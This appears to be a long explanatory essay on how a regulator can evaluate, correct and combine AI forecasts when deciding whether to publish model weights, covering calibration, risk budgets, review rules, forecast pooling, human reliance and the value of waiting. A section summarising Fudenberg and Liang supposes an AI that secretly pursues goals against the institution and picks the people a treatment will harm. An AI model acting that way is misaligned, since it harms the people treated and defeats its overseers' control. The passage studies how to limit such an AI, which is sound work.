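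Scores based on a single threshold did not show the problem. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same simulated worlds, with a correlation of +0.45. They also did better when the researchers turned the five quantiles into probabilities for a single threshold, with a correlation of +0.50 for the quantities that often fall, so the form of the question did not cause the difference. A buyer who chose a forecaster by its Brier score could therefore choose one that makes worse forecasts of the upper tail.

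Telling the models that a trend "may or may not continue" did not reliably help. Naming the country and start date restored the advantage of capable models for COVID-19. It made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In one forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazil's hyperinflation might stabilise after a currency reform, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

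The researchers compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On crashing series at the longest range, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse after the extra training. The study set reasoning models to minimal effort for time series, but that doesn't seem to explain their errors, because in the simulated world the reversal was stronger among the models that reasoned as they normally would.

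A high upper tail can be useful. In the severe measles seasons, the more capable models' 90% quantiles were closer to the actual peaks, but they lost that advantage on the many ordinary seasons. A hospital might accept some empty beds in exchange for better forecasts of severe seasons. But if it regarded a missing bed as nine times as bad as an empty one and planned on the 90% quantile, the pinball loss would weight the two errors in the same ratio as the hospital does. On that measure, more capable models did worse at 16 weeks.

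Merrill and colleagues did not test forecasts of AI capabilities. Those forecasts may also involve fast growth that could slow or break, but that doesn't show that a capable AI forecaster will set the upper tail too high. Astral Codex Ten says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If the regulator lowered the upper end of every forecast because of the measles results, it could make a forecast of AI progress worse.

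AI weather models tend to err in the opposite direction when the weather is more extreme than anything in their training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared several AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the European weather centre's physics-based model. AI models have beaten that model on many standard tests, but on record heat, cold and wind, the AI models had larger errors at nearly every lead time and forecast too few records.

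In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all the strong tropical cyclones from one model's training data. The model still forecast general weather about as well as before, but it could not forecast the most violent storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Average accuracy did not reveal this failure or the one with epidemics, so the regulator has to test forecasts of extreme events separately. For the laboratory, the regulator could check whether demand exceeds the forecast's 80% quantile in about a fifth of years or comparable cases, and by how much when it does.

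### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the forecaster has put the risk of serious harm at about 3% for each of 20 comparable models, and the developers published them all, and none caused any. That record wouldn't be enough for the regulator to confirm the forecasts. If the true risk were 10% for each model, there would still be a 12% chance of 20 harmless releases in a row. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the record can't rule out a risk of up to about 14% per model.

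To be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below the 3.85% threshold, the regulator needs enough cases that a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were 3.85%. With n independent cases, that chance is (1 − 0.0385)^n, which first falls below 5% when n is 77. A single harmful case raises the number needed to 122. The catastrophe on the regulator's list has a probability of 0.01%, and confirming that figure as an upper limit with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean cases.

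A well-calibrated forecaster would usually fail a test that requires all 77 cases to be harmless, because if the risk is 3%, as forecast, the chance of that is only about 10%. For an 80% chance of showing that a true rate of 3% is below 3.85%, the regulator would need roughly 3,000 cases, because the two figures are so close. Few regulators will ever make that many decisions about model weights, and the cases would not be independent if a single criminal group could exploit several models.

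The regulator therefore has to test its forecaster mainly on other improbable events whose outcomes become known quickly. It could ask, for example, whether attackers will exploit a newly announced software flaw within a month. Thousands of such questions can show whether the forecaster tends to confuse 3% with 6%, but not whether it forecasts the effects of publishing model weights equally well. The regulator can partly test this by also scoring forecasts of the steps that would lead to harm.

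### Correcting the forecasts

If the forecaster's errors follow a stable pattern, the regulator can correct for them, which statisticians call recalibration. Suppose the forecaster gave each of 1,000 events a 3% chance and 60 of them happened. The regulator would then treat the next 3% forecast as 6% and withhold the weights.

The correction needs plenty of data close to the threshold. With 60 events in 1,000 forecasts, the true frequency is probably between about 4.5% and 7.5%, which is above the regulator's 3.85% threshold. With 6 events in 100, the range is about 2% to 13%, so the regulator could not tell whether the true frequency is above or below the threshold. Even with enough data, the corrected figure of 6% could be wrong for every event. If half the events given 3% had a true risk of 1% and the other half 11%, 6% would be the correct average but too high for the first half and too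 low for the second.

A correction may not carry over to another subject, either. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested AI models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text and are used for quick decisions, such as whether to block a message. One model, Jev, had an average calibration gap of 3.4 points on possibly harmful requests and 29 points on sorting scientific papers. A new version of a forecaster can also make old corrections wrong, so the regulator should check them after every update.

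Messoudi and Mansar's alternative does not require calibrated scores. The institution decides what share of the cases it lets through may turn out to be harmful, which they call a risk budget. It then uses past cases with known outcomes to find a cut-off score that keeps the share within this budget, and takes the protective action in every case that scores above the cut-off.

The method guards against choosing a cut-off that did well on past cases only by chance. Before looking at the outcomes, the institution lists possible cut-offs in the order it will test them. For each one, it counts the past cases below the cut-off and the harmful ones among them, then calculates the probability of seeing so few harmful cases if the true rate equalled the budget. If that probability is low enough, it certifies the cut-off and tests the next. It stops at the first failure and uses the highest cut-off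 that passed.

Suppose the regulator sets a budget of 3.85%, wants 95% confidence, and starts with a cut-off of 2%. Two of the 200 past cases below it were harmful. If the true rate were 3.85%, the chance of 2 or fewer harmful cases would be 1.6%, which is under 5%, so the cut-off passes. The next cut-off is 3%, and 7 of the 300 past cases below it were harmful. The observed rate is only 2.3%, but a true rate of 3.85% would give 7 or fewer about 11% of the time, so this cut-off fails and the regulator uses 2%.

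Messoudi and Mansar compared this method with two simpler ones on six datasets. Setting the cut-off equal to the budget, as if the scores were perfectly calibrated, exceeded the budget on new cases in 42% of the settings they could measure, once by 73 percentage points. Choosing the cut-off that had worked on past cases exceeded the budget in 52%, usually by a small amount. The certified cut-offs exceeded it in 7.8%. But with a budget of 5%, the method found a usable cut-off for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. For the other 37, the institution would have to protect in every case.

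The guarantee holds for a finite number of past cases, but only if future cases come from the same source. New AI models differ from old ones, and criminals change their methods, so an AI regulator can't count on that. A risk budget also limits only the average risk of everything below the cut-off. If 900 published models each carried a risk of 1% and another 100 each carried 20%, the average would be 2.9%, within the regulator's budget, even though the regulator should have withheld the 100. The budget can limit the damage from a badly calibrated forecaster, but the regulator still needs to compare each model's probability with the action threshold.

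### When acting on a forecast spoils the test

All these methods need known outcomes, but the regulator gets none for the models it withholds. Its record will therefore contain outcomes only for forecasts below 3.85%.

This can make a good forecaster hard to recognise. In the earlier example, A correctly gave 10% to 200 models. A regulator that followed A would withhold them and have no evidence that 10% was right. It would see outcomes only for the 700 models given 1%, where A and B made identical forecasts. If it followed B, it would publish the 200 models, and the 20 disasters would expose B's error. After a few years without disasters, officials who had followed A might conclude that A exaggerated the risk.

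For reversible decisions, an institution can deal with this by occasionally not acting on a warning. A bank could approve a small random sample of the loans it would normally refuse and see how many borrowers repay. The regulator can't do the same with model weights, because it couldn't take back any that proved harmful. But it can let a few vetted researchers try to misuse a withheld model under supervision, or record forecasts for releases in countries where it has no power to intervene. Both methods can reveal whether the models given 10% are more dangerous than those given 1%, though neither shows exactly what publication would have caused.

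A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose the forecaster gives a model a 6% chance of enabling serious harm, the developer responds by strengthening the safeguards, and the risk falls to 3%. The forecast was right when it was made, but if this happens every time, only 3% of such models will enable serious harm. A regulator that recalibrates on this record will read the next 6% as 3%. If it gives the developer that lower figure and the developer decides extra safeguards are unnecessary, the risk stays at 6% and the regulator publishes the model.

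A forecast can also help cause the harm it predicts. For example, a public forecast that criminals will find a model useful may draw their attention to it, and the forecaster then looks accurate partly because the forecast influenced them.

The regulator can reduce the problem by stating in each test question what people will do, for example by asking for the probability of harm if the developer adds no further safeguards. It should score that forecast only if the developer added none, and remember that such cases may be unusual. It can seal forecasts used only as tests until the outcome is known, so that nobody reacts to them. It can't seal the forecasts it uses for its own decisions, but it can record the date of each one, who saw it and what they changed afterwards.

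## Deciding when to follow, override or combine forecasts

The regulator now has a threshold and some evidence of how well its AI forecaster performs near it. In each case, it still has to decide whether to act on the forecast, override it, combine it with another forecast or pay for more evidence. A reliance rule specifies in advance which to do. To set the rule, the regulator can compare how much it stands to lose from each option, as it does when choosing between publishing and withholding.

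### When to send a case to a reviewer

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition machines that could decline to answer, an ability engineers call the reject option. If a wrong answer costs $10 and a person's answer costs $1, the machine should hand a case to a person whenever its own chance of being wrong is more than 10%.

In this simple form, the rule treats all errors as equally costly and the person as infallible. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, drop both assumptions. Let h be the cost of a review and a the reviewer's accuracy. The regulator should send a case to review when

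expected loss from acting on the forecast > h + (1 − a) × (p × c_FN + (1 − p) × c_FP).

The left side is p × c_FN if the regulator would otherwise publish, and (1 − p) × c_FP if it would withhold. The last term on the right is the expected damage from the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose an expert panel costs 0.5 units per case and correctly judges 90% of harmful models and 90% of safe ones.

| Forecast | Expected loss from acting on it | Expected loss with review | Saving from review |
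|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 (publish) | 0.95 | −0.45 |
| 2% | 2.00 (publish) | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 3% | 3.00 (publish) | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| 4% | 3.84 (withhold) | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| 15% | 3.40 (withhold) | 2.34 | 1.06 |
| 40% | 2.40 (withhold) | 4.74 | −2.34 |

The panel is worth using for forecasts between about 1% and 23%. At 40%, a review does more harm than good because the panel would clear one harmful model in ten. If the panel has time for only a few cases, it should take those near the action threshold, where a review saves the most. If each review cost 3 units instead of 0.5, the range would shrink to 3.8% to 4.4%, and the regulator would follow the 3% forecast without a review.

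A reviewer's overall accuracy can be misleading. Because few models are harmful, a panel could miss four in five of the harmful ones and still be right 90% of the time. At a forecast of 3%, the expected loss from the panel's errors would be 2.70 units. Adding the review fee would bring the total to 3.20 units, more than the expected loss from publishing without a review.

Yu and colleagues tested such rules on a classifier that uses weather and river data to estimate whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They assigned a penalty of 100 to missing a warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the expert is always right, they should check a day the classifier labels safe if the chance of error is above 1%, but a day it labels too warm only if that chance is above 33%.

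On 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, the classifier's loss was 0.596 units a day when it acted alone with a threshold adjusted for the losses from different errors. Chow's rule, applied to the classifier's own confidence, reduced this to 0.416 by sending 31% of days to a perfect expert. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate system to predict the classifier's errors. It identified risky days slightly better, but it sent 44% of days to review and the loss was 0.567. The classifier was right on about 93% of the days this system sent to review, so a reviewer who was right only 90% of the time made the final decisions less accurate.

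The classifier was then applied to ten other river stations without retraining. It was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days, but Chow's rule never sent more than 36% of days to review, because it relied on the classifier's confidence. A safeguard that measured how far each day's data lay from the training data flagged every day at every station, which showed that the rivers were unfamiliar but not which days were risky. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only with a perfect reviewer who had unlimited time. When reviewers were 95% accurate and checked exactly half the days, the average daily cost was 1.773 with the safeguard, 1.778 with Chow's rule and 1.865 with no review.

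All the reviewers were simulated, and their mistakes did not depend on how hard a case was, whereas real experts may fail on the same cases as the AI. Even so, the results suggest that the regulator should send any unfamiliar kind of model to the panel, whatever the AI forecasts, and should have enough reviewers for a year in which most new models are unfamiliar.

### An accurate AI that does not flag its errors

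Fong's *95% Accuracy Is Not All You Need* summarises a model by the economists Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans of using an AI whose wrong answers look just like its right ones. A decision-maker gains from a correct action, loses from a wrong one and gets zero from doing nothing. The AI always gives an answer. A statistical method finds the right answer less often, but returns nothing when it fails to find it. The decision-maker can also pay to verify an answer.

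The regulator's figures fit this model. Publishing a safe model gains 4 units compared with withholding it, and publishing a harmful one loses 100. Suppose an AI calls every model in a group "safe", and 95% of them are safe. An older test clears 60% of the group and never clears a harmful model. For simplicity, the regulator withholds any model that fails a check or that the older test does not clear.

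| Policy | Average gain per model, compared with withholding all of them |
|---|---|
| Publish on the AI's answer alone | −1.2 |
| Publish only what the older test clears | 2.4 |
| Verify the AI's answer at a cost of 1 | 2.8 |
| Verify the AI's answer at a cost of 2 | 1.8 |
| Verify the AI's answer at a cost of 4 | −0.2 |

Following the AI is worse than refusing every model, even though the AI is right 19 times out of 20. If verification costs less than 1.4 units, it makes the AI the best option. If verification costs more, the regulator should use the older test, even if the AI is free. *95% is Not All You Need*, a talk abstract, concludes that AI is most valuable when people can detect its errors cheaply, especially where errors are costly. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) adds that maximising an AI's overall accuracy is generally not the best way to train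 it if people will combine its predictions with other checks.

Fong points out that the model assumes perfect human verification and an AI that gives no warning when it is wrong. Neither assumption quite holds for the regulator. Misuse tests can miss a danger, so some risk would remain after verification. But a calibrated forecaster gives a warning, because its probabilities separate the riskier cases from the safer ones. Suppose the same AI gave half the models a 0.5% risk and the other half 9.5%. The average risk is still 5%, but the regulator could publish the first half and withhold the rest, which would turn the loss of 1.2 units per model into a gain of 1.74.

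For the same reason, the regulator needs to know which kinds of task the errors occur in. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) recommends that AI providers report performance by task category, so that each organisation can weight the results by the work it does.

### Limiting an AI's discretion by group

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI's errors are accidental. An AI might also pursue a different goal from the institution's without anyone noticing. In the working paper *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask how much discretion an institution should give an AI that may be working for or against it.

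In the model, the institution sorts people into groups and knows how often a treatment helps in each group. It can fix the share of each group that the AI treats and limit what the AI learns about individuals. The AI then chooses whom to treat. In the best case, it picks the people the treatment will help. In the worst case, it picks those the treatment will harm, and the facts the institution doesn't know are also as unfavourable as possible.

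Suppose treatment helps four-ninths of a group, and each success is worth 1 and each failure −1. If the AI has full information and must treat four-ninths of the group, the result is 4/9 in the best case and −4/9 in the worst. An institution that gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 values this at −1/9, so it would prefer to treat nobody, which is worth 0. Now suppose the AI can still identify people who are certain to benefit, but cannot single out anyone whose chance of benefiting is below one-third. If it treats one-sixth of the group, the result is 1/6 in the best case and −1/18 in the worst. The same weights value this at 1/36, slightly better than treating nobody.

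The restriction works because it limits only one kind of information. When treatment is unlikely to help, an aligned AI needs evidence of who would benefit anyway, while a misaligned AI needs evidence of who would suffer most. The institution should therefore allow the first kind of evidence and limit the second. In groups where treatment usually helps, it should allow evidence of who would be harmed and limit evidence of who would benefit. Fixing the share of people treated is not enough by itself, because with unrestricted information any increase in the best-case gain increases the worst-case loss by the same amount.

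Fudenberg and Liang also show which groups' decisions an institution should delegate to the AI. When the two errors are equally bad, the institution should start with the groups whose treatment success rate is closest to 50%. In their example, treatment helps 44% of people aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75 and 10% of those over 75. As the institution puts more weight on the worst case, it stops relying on the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest last.

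When costs are unequal, the order of delegation depends on how far each group's probability is from the action threshold, adjusted for how far evidence could move that probability. The regulator would therefore delegate a group of models with a 3% rate of harm before one with a 0.1% rate. The paper leaves out groups with rates between the regulator's 3.85% threshold and 50%, and these groups might include many of the most capable models. Fixing a share also requires a large group, so it could work for thousands of routine requests to use a model but not for the year's five most powerful models.

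### Combining two forecasts

Suppose the panel gives a probability of 6% instead of a verdict, while the AI forecaster still gives 3%. The regulator's threshold lies between these forecasts, so what the regulator does depends on how it combines them.

The simple average is 4.5%. Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds are 3/97 for the AI forecaster and 6/94 for the panel, so their geometric mean is 0.044, or a probability of 4.3%. The regulator would withhold the weights under either method. But if it treats the forecasts as independent evidence and starts from an even chance of harm, it multiplies the odds without taking the square root, gets a probability of 0.2%, and publishes the weights.

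Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each method is correct. Averaging is correct if the forecasts assume different circumstances, only one of which will apply. For example, the AI forecaster might have assumed that the developer will publish only the weights, while the panel assumed that it will also publish the training code. If these two scenarios are equally likely, the overall risk is the average, 4.5%.

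Multiplying is correct if both forecasts are calibrated, both start from the same prior probability, and their evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. The prior is the probability of harm before anyone has looked at the evidence about this model. Each forecast already includes it, so the regulator has to remove one copy:

combined odds = (AI forecaster's odds × panel's odds) / prior odds.

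An even prior has odds of 1, so it drops out of the formula. But few people would start by assuming that half of all models enable serious harm, and other priors give very different results.

| Method | Combined probability | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.5% | Withhold |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.3% | Withhold |
| Independent evidence, 50% prior | 0.2% | Publish |
| Independent evidence, 10% prior | 1.7% | Publish |
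| Independent evidence, 3% prior | 6.0% | Withhold |
| Independent evidence, 1% prior | 16.3% | Withhold |

A lower prior gives a higher combined forecast because each forecast is judged against the prior. Forecasts of 3% and 6% are both reassuring if 10% of models are harmful, but if only 1% are, both are alarming, and together they are more alarming than either alone. The regulator would publish only if the prior were above about 4.7%.

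The geometric mean is correct when both forecasts repeat the same evidence, or when both forecasters exaggerate their evidence in a particular way, for example by reporting odds of 16 to 1 when the evidence supports 4 to 1. But two perfect forecasters with the same evidence would give the same number. If one says 3% and the other 6%, one of them has made a mistake or knows something the other doesn't, and the geometric mean is only a reasonable compromise.

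Organisers of forecasting tournaments sometimes push a combined forecast further from 50%, and Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores. The regulator should be wary of doing this, because raising the combined odds of 0.044 to the power of 1.04 would be enough to bring the forecast below 3.85% and reverse the decision. Tests at a 50% threshold would not reveal the problem. In the paper's simulations, averaging, the geometric mean and multiplication all led to the same decisions at 50% but different ones at 20% and 80%.

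Agreement among several AI forecasters can be especially misleading. Suppose three of them read the same safety report and each gives a probability of 3%. Treating their forecasts as independent would give a combined probability of 22% if the prior was 1%, or 0.2% if the prior was 10%. But if the report was the only evidence, the combined probability should still be 3%, because the second and third forecasts add no new information. Asking several forecasters can average out random variation, but it can't correct an error in the report or a gap in their shared training data.

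Forecasters often share only some of their evidence, and no fixed adjustment works in those cases. Tammet and colleagues simulated two forecasters who had one observation in common and one each of their own. Even the best single correction to their odds fell short, because the right correction differed from case to case. An institution therefore has to record which evidence each forecaster used. If the regulator's panel and AI forecaster both relied mainly on the developer's own tests, multiplying their odds would count those tests twice, so using one of the two averages is safer. If the panel saw the AI's 3% forecast before settling on 6%, it may already have taken that forecast into account, and the regulator should use 6% alone.

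### How people rely on AI in practice

A reliance rule also has to work with the people who will apply it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman, 2024) proposes a way to measure people's performance. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and distinguishes the harm caused by following it too often or too rarely from the harm caused by following it in the wrong cases.

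Suppose that officials disagree with an AI in 100 cases, that the AI is right in 70 of them, and that the files contain enough information to tell which. With perfect decisions, the officials would get all 100 right. They follow the AI only 50 times, so even if they chose those cases perfectly, they would get 80 right, but they actually get 56. They lose 20 cases by following the AI too rarely and another 24 by choosing the wrong cases. Telling them to trust the AI more could recover some of the 20, but to recover the 24 they need better information about when the AI fails.

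*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. The AI was an image classifier, an older kind of system than today's language models. Its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, though information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

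*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites this experiment and research on hiring and pretrial courts as evidence that professionals underuse AI recommendations. Almog tested whether concern for reputation is one reason. In July 2025, he hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with an AI's help. They knew that an evaluator would help decide who got better-paid work and had been told to consider only expected accuracy.

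When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, the workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the share fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew of their good records did not help. Their fear of being judged for using the AI was reasonable, because when Almog had returning workers rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of its advice slightly more than one wrong answer. A regulator that published how often each official followed the forecaster might therefore get more overrides and worse decisions.

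People may also put in less effort when the AI makes the final decision. In the theoretical model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an organisation is more likely to leave the decision to its staff when it needs them to investigate carefully, even when the AI's choices would match its aims better. This gives the regulator a reason to have the panel make the decision itself instead of only approving the AI's.

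Another common mistake is base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how rare something is. Suppose a test flags 80% of harmful models and 10% of safe ones. If 3% of models are harmful, a flagged model has only about a 20% chance of being harmful, but many people would guess near 80%.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied what happens when an AI makes a similar mistake. They asked 46 members of the British public to decide from symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, and described dengue as very rare in Europe. Each person then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. One AI had learned from equal numbers of each disease, and the other mostly from dengue cases. Both used random forests, a technique from 2001, and the researchers chose the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

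When a person was wrong and the AI was right, people switched to the balanced AI's answer 55% of the time on average, but to the dengue-heavy AI's only 12% of the time. They seemed to notice that the dengue-heavy AI diagnosed dengue too often, and then ignored it even when it was right. But it still influenced them. They chose dengue more often after seeing its advice and, as the trials went on, before seeing it too. The study was small, its participants were not doctors, and the analysis of changes over time was not planned in advance. If officials respond the same way, an AI forecaster that predicts a rare harm too often could lose their trust and still distort their judgement.

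Repeated false alarms can similarly make people less likely to heed warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The study was observational, so other differences between places could explain part of the result.

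The regulator will get many false alarms even if its forecaster is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 3.85%, it will withhold models that have a 5% forecast, and about 19 in 20 of those would have done no serious harm. Officials who expect most warnings to come true will think the system has failed. The regulator should tell them in advance how many false alarms to expect, and judge the forecaster by whether there are more than that. It can also reserve urgent alerts for cases that need immediate action. Raising the threshold is justified only if fatigue from false alarms does more damage than the extra misses would.

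### What a written reliance rule must specify

The regulator should begin its rule with the range of forecasts that leads to each action. With a fee of 0.5 units and a panel that is 90% accurate, it could publish when the forecast is below 1%, withhold when it is above 23%, and send everything in between to the panel. It should record the costs and the panel accuracy used to set these limits, so that it can recalculate the limits when either changes. It should also estimate the panel's accuracy on harmful and safe models separately, using test cases with known answers.

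The rule then needs a list of exceptions that send a model to the panel whatever the forecast. These could include a new type of model, missing test results, or an untested update to the AI forecaster. The rule must also specify what happens if the panel is full or misses its deadline. Otherwise the default will depend on the law or on whichever official is on duty. Because publishing weights is hard to reverse, the regulator could keep them unpublished until the review is finished, although the delay has its own drawbacks.

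The rule for combining forecasts should specify the formula and the prior before anyone sees the numbers, just as the regulator fixes its range of cost ratios in advance. The panel should record its own probability and its evidence before it sees the AI forecast. If the panel then changes its probability, the regulator should keep both versions.

An official should be able to override a forecast because of evidence the forecaster lacked, such as a report that criminals have already obtained the model, but not because the stakes feel too high, since the threshold already accounts for them. The official should record the evidence and a replacement probability, so that the regulator can compare its accuracy with the original forecast's if the outcome becomes known. Auditors need those records, but managers should not rate staff by how often they agree with the AI, given Almog's results.

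Finally, the regulator should define when the rule stops applying. It could suspend automatic decisions if more of the published models led to harm than the forecasts implied, or if reviewers began clearing cases faster than they could read them. It should set those limits when it isn't reviewing a particular model.

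## Irreversible errors and the value of waiting

So far the regulator has had to choose between publishing the weights now, with an expected loss of 3.00, and withholding them for good, with an expected loss of 3.88. But it can also withhold the weights for a year, learn more about the model and then decide, whereas a release is final. The action threshold of 3.85% does not account for this difference, so a regulator that expects to learn something useful will publish too readily if it relies on that threshold.

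### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out the value of waiting in the case of wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a government could develop now or later. Development was permanent, and nobody yet knew how much people would come to value the land in its natural state. Waiting let the government use later evidence about that value in its decision, and Arrow and Fisher called this extra benefit quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

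Neither result depends on a dislike of risk. A government that cares only about average outcomes should still value waiting, because waiting lets it avoid some mistakes.

### The release decision over two periods

Suppose a year's delay causes a loss of 1 unit if the model is safe and no loss if it is harmful. Withholding a safe model permanently still causes a total loss of 4 units, including the 1 from the first year. Evaluators test the model during the year. A perfect test is always right, while a more realistic one flags 80% of harmful models and 10% of safe ones.

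| Plan | Loss if harmful (3%) | Loss if safe (97%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 100 | 1 | 3.97 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then withhold for good | 0 | 4 | 3.88 |
| Wait, then follow the realistic test | 20 | 1.3 | 1.86 |
| Wait, then follow the perfect test | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |

With the realistic test, one in five harmful models gets through, for an average loss of 20. The delay causes a loss of 1 for every safe model. The test also flags one in ten safe models, and each of these adds a further loss of 3 because the regulator then withholds it for good.

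Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to someone who waits:

quasi-option value = lowest expected loss after waiting without learning − expected loss after waiting with learning.

This is 2.91 units (3.88 − 0.97) for the perfect test and 2.02 units for the realistic test. With either test, waiting is better than publishing now.

The option to wait also changes the threshold. If p is the probability of harm, the expected loss is 100p from publishing now and 1 − p from waiting for the perfect test. These are equal when p is 1/101, so the regulator should publish at once only if the forecast is below about 1%. With the realistic test, the limit is 1.6%. The forecast of 3% is below the one-shot threshold but above both of these limits.

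The result depends on the loss from delay. If that loss is d units when the model is safe, waiting for the perfect test has an expected loss of 0.97 × d, which exceeds 3.00 once d is more than about 3.09. For the realistic test, the limit is about 2.3. Bernanke (1980) gives the same rule for businesses in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. A business should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

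### Real options

A 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to investment in general. A firm that can build a factory now or later is much like the owner of a financial option, who has the right to buy a share at a fixed price but no obligation to do so. Building the factory uses up the option. The firm should therefore commit only if the project's value exceeds its cost by a margin, which grows with uncertainty. This approach is called real options.

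Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, includes a standard version of the mathematics. The value of the project drifts upwards at an average rate μ, with random changes of typical size σ, and the firm discounts future income at a rate r. It should invest when

value of the project ≥ β/(β − 1) × cost,

where β is the positive solution of ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0. With an average growth rate of 2.5% a year and a discount rate of 10%, the project must be worth 1.53 times its cost if σ is 10%, and 2.37 times its cost if σ is 30%. The formula assumes that the opportunity never expires and that no competitor can take it.

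Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who is going to wait anyway, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of waiting when learning will follow. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two are related, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) gives the exact relation. With the perfect test, the regulator's quasi-option value is 2.91, but the net value of waiting is 3.00 − 0.97, or 2.03. The difference of 0.88 is what the regulator would lose by waiting if it learned nothing. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify a delay, and the regulator should use the net value to decide.

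*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from this literature, that AI systems designed to maximise expected utility are biased towards committing too early. This is true of a system that considers only acting now or never. But an expected-loss calculation can favour waiting when waiting is one of the options, as the table above shows.

### Information that can change the decision

Waiting has quasi-option value only if information that could change the decision arrives while the regulator can still use it. Suppose the regulator will withhold the model permanently if the perfect test isn't ready in time. Waiting then beats publishing now only if the test has at least a 30% chance of being ready in time. A promise of "further research" with no date or method may not meet that standard.

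Some information arrives only after people start using a model. If testers can't anticipate what criminals would try, the regulator may learn almost nothing from a year in which nobody uses the model. The delay then has little or no quasi-option value, however serious or permanent the possible harm.

Even an accurate test may not change the regulator's decision. At a forecast of 15%, the realistic test would flag some models and clear others, but even a cleared model would have a 3.8% chance of being harmful. After a year's delay, permanently withholding a safe model adds a loss of only 3 units, so the action threshold is 3/103, or 2.9%. Since 3.8% is above that threshold, the regulator would withhold the model whatever the result. The realistic test is useful only for forecasts between about 1.6% and 11.9%.

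The regulator can ask its AI forecaster in advance how each test result would change the forecast. For the 3% model, the realistic test has a 12% chance of raising the forecast to about 20% and an 88% chance of lowering it to 0.7%. Weighted by their chances, these should average 3%, and they do. If the possible results would raise the forecast on average, it should already be higher. If the forecast would stay at 3% whatever the result, the regulator has no reason to wait for the test.

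Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, propose the A-value for cases in which nobody has a trusted starting probability. It is the highest cost at which a further study is still worth running, given the first study's estimate and margin of error. They calculated it for 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million roll-out in each case. The median was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000 because a few programmes had very high values. A second study costing $500,000 was worth running for only three of the 42. More evidence was worth little in most cases and a great deal in a few, which is a reason not to apply the same delay to every decision. The A-value leaves out the benefits lost during the wait, which are the regulator's main loss.

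### When waiting also closes options

Waiting preserves the regulator's options only if others don't cause the same harm in the meantime. Suppose that, with probability q, a foreign developer publishes a similar model during the year, and that it is harmful if this one is. Any harm would then occur whatever the regulator did. Even with a perfect test, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.97 + 3q, so waiting is better than publishing only if q is below about 68%. The same calculation applies if thieves might steal the weights.

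This reasoning can be self-fulfilling. If regulators in two countries are each sure that the other will publish, both will publish and each will lose 3.00 units, although each would have lost 0.97 if both had waited. An agreement to wait would therefore be worth up to 2.03 units to each regulator. Tewari treats competition only as a fixed loss from delay and leaves such races to later work.

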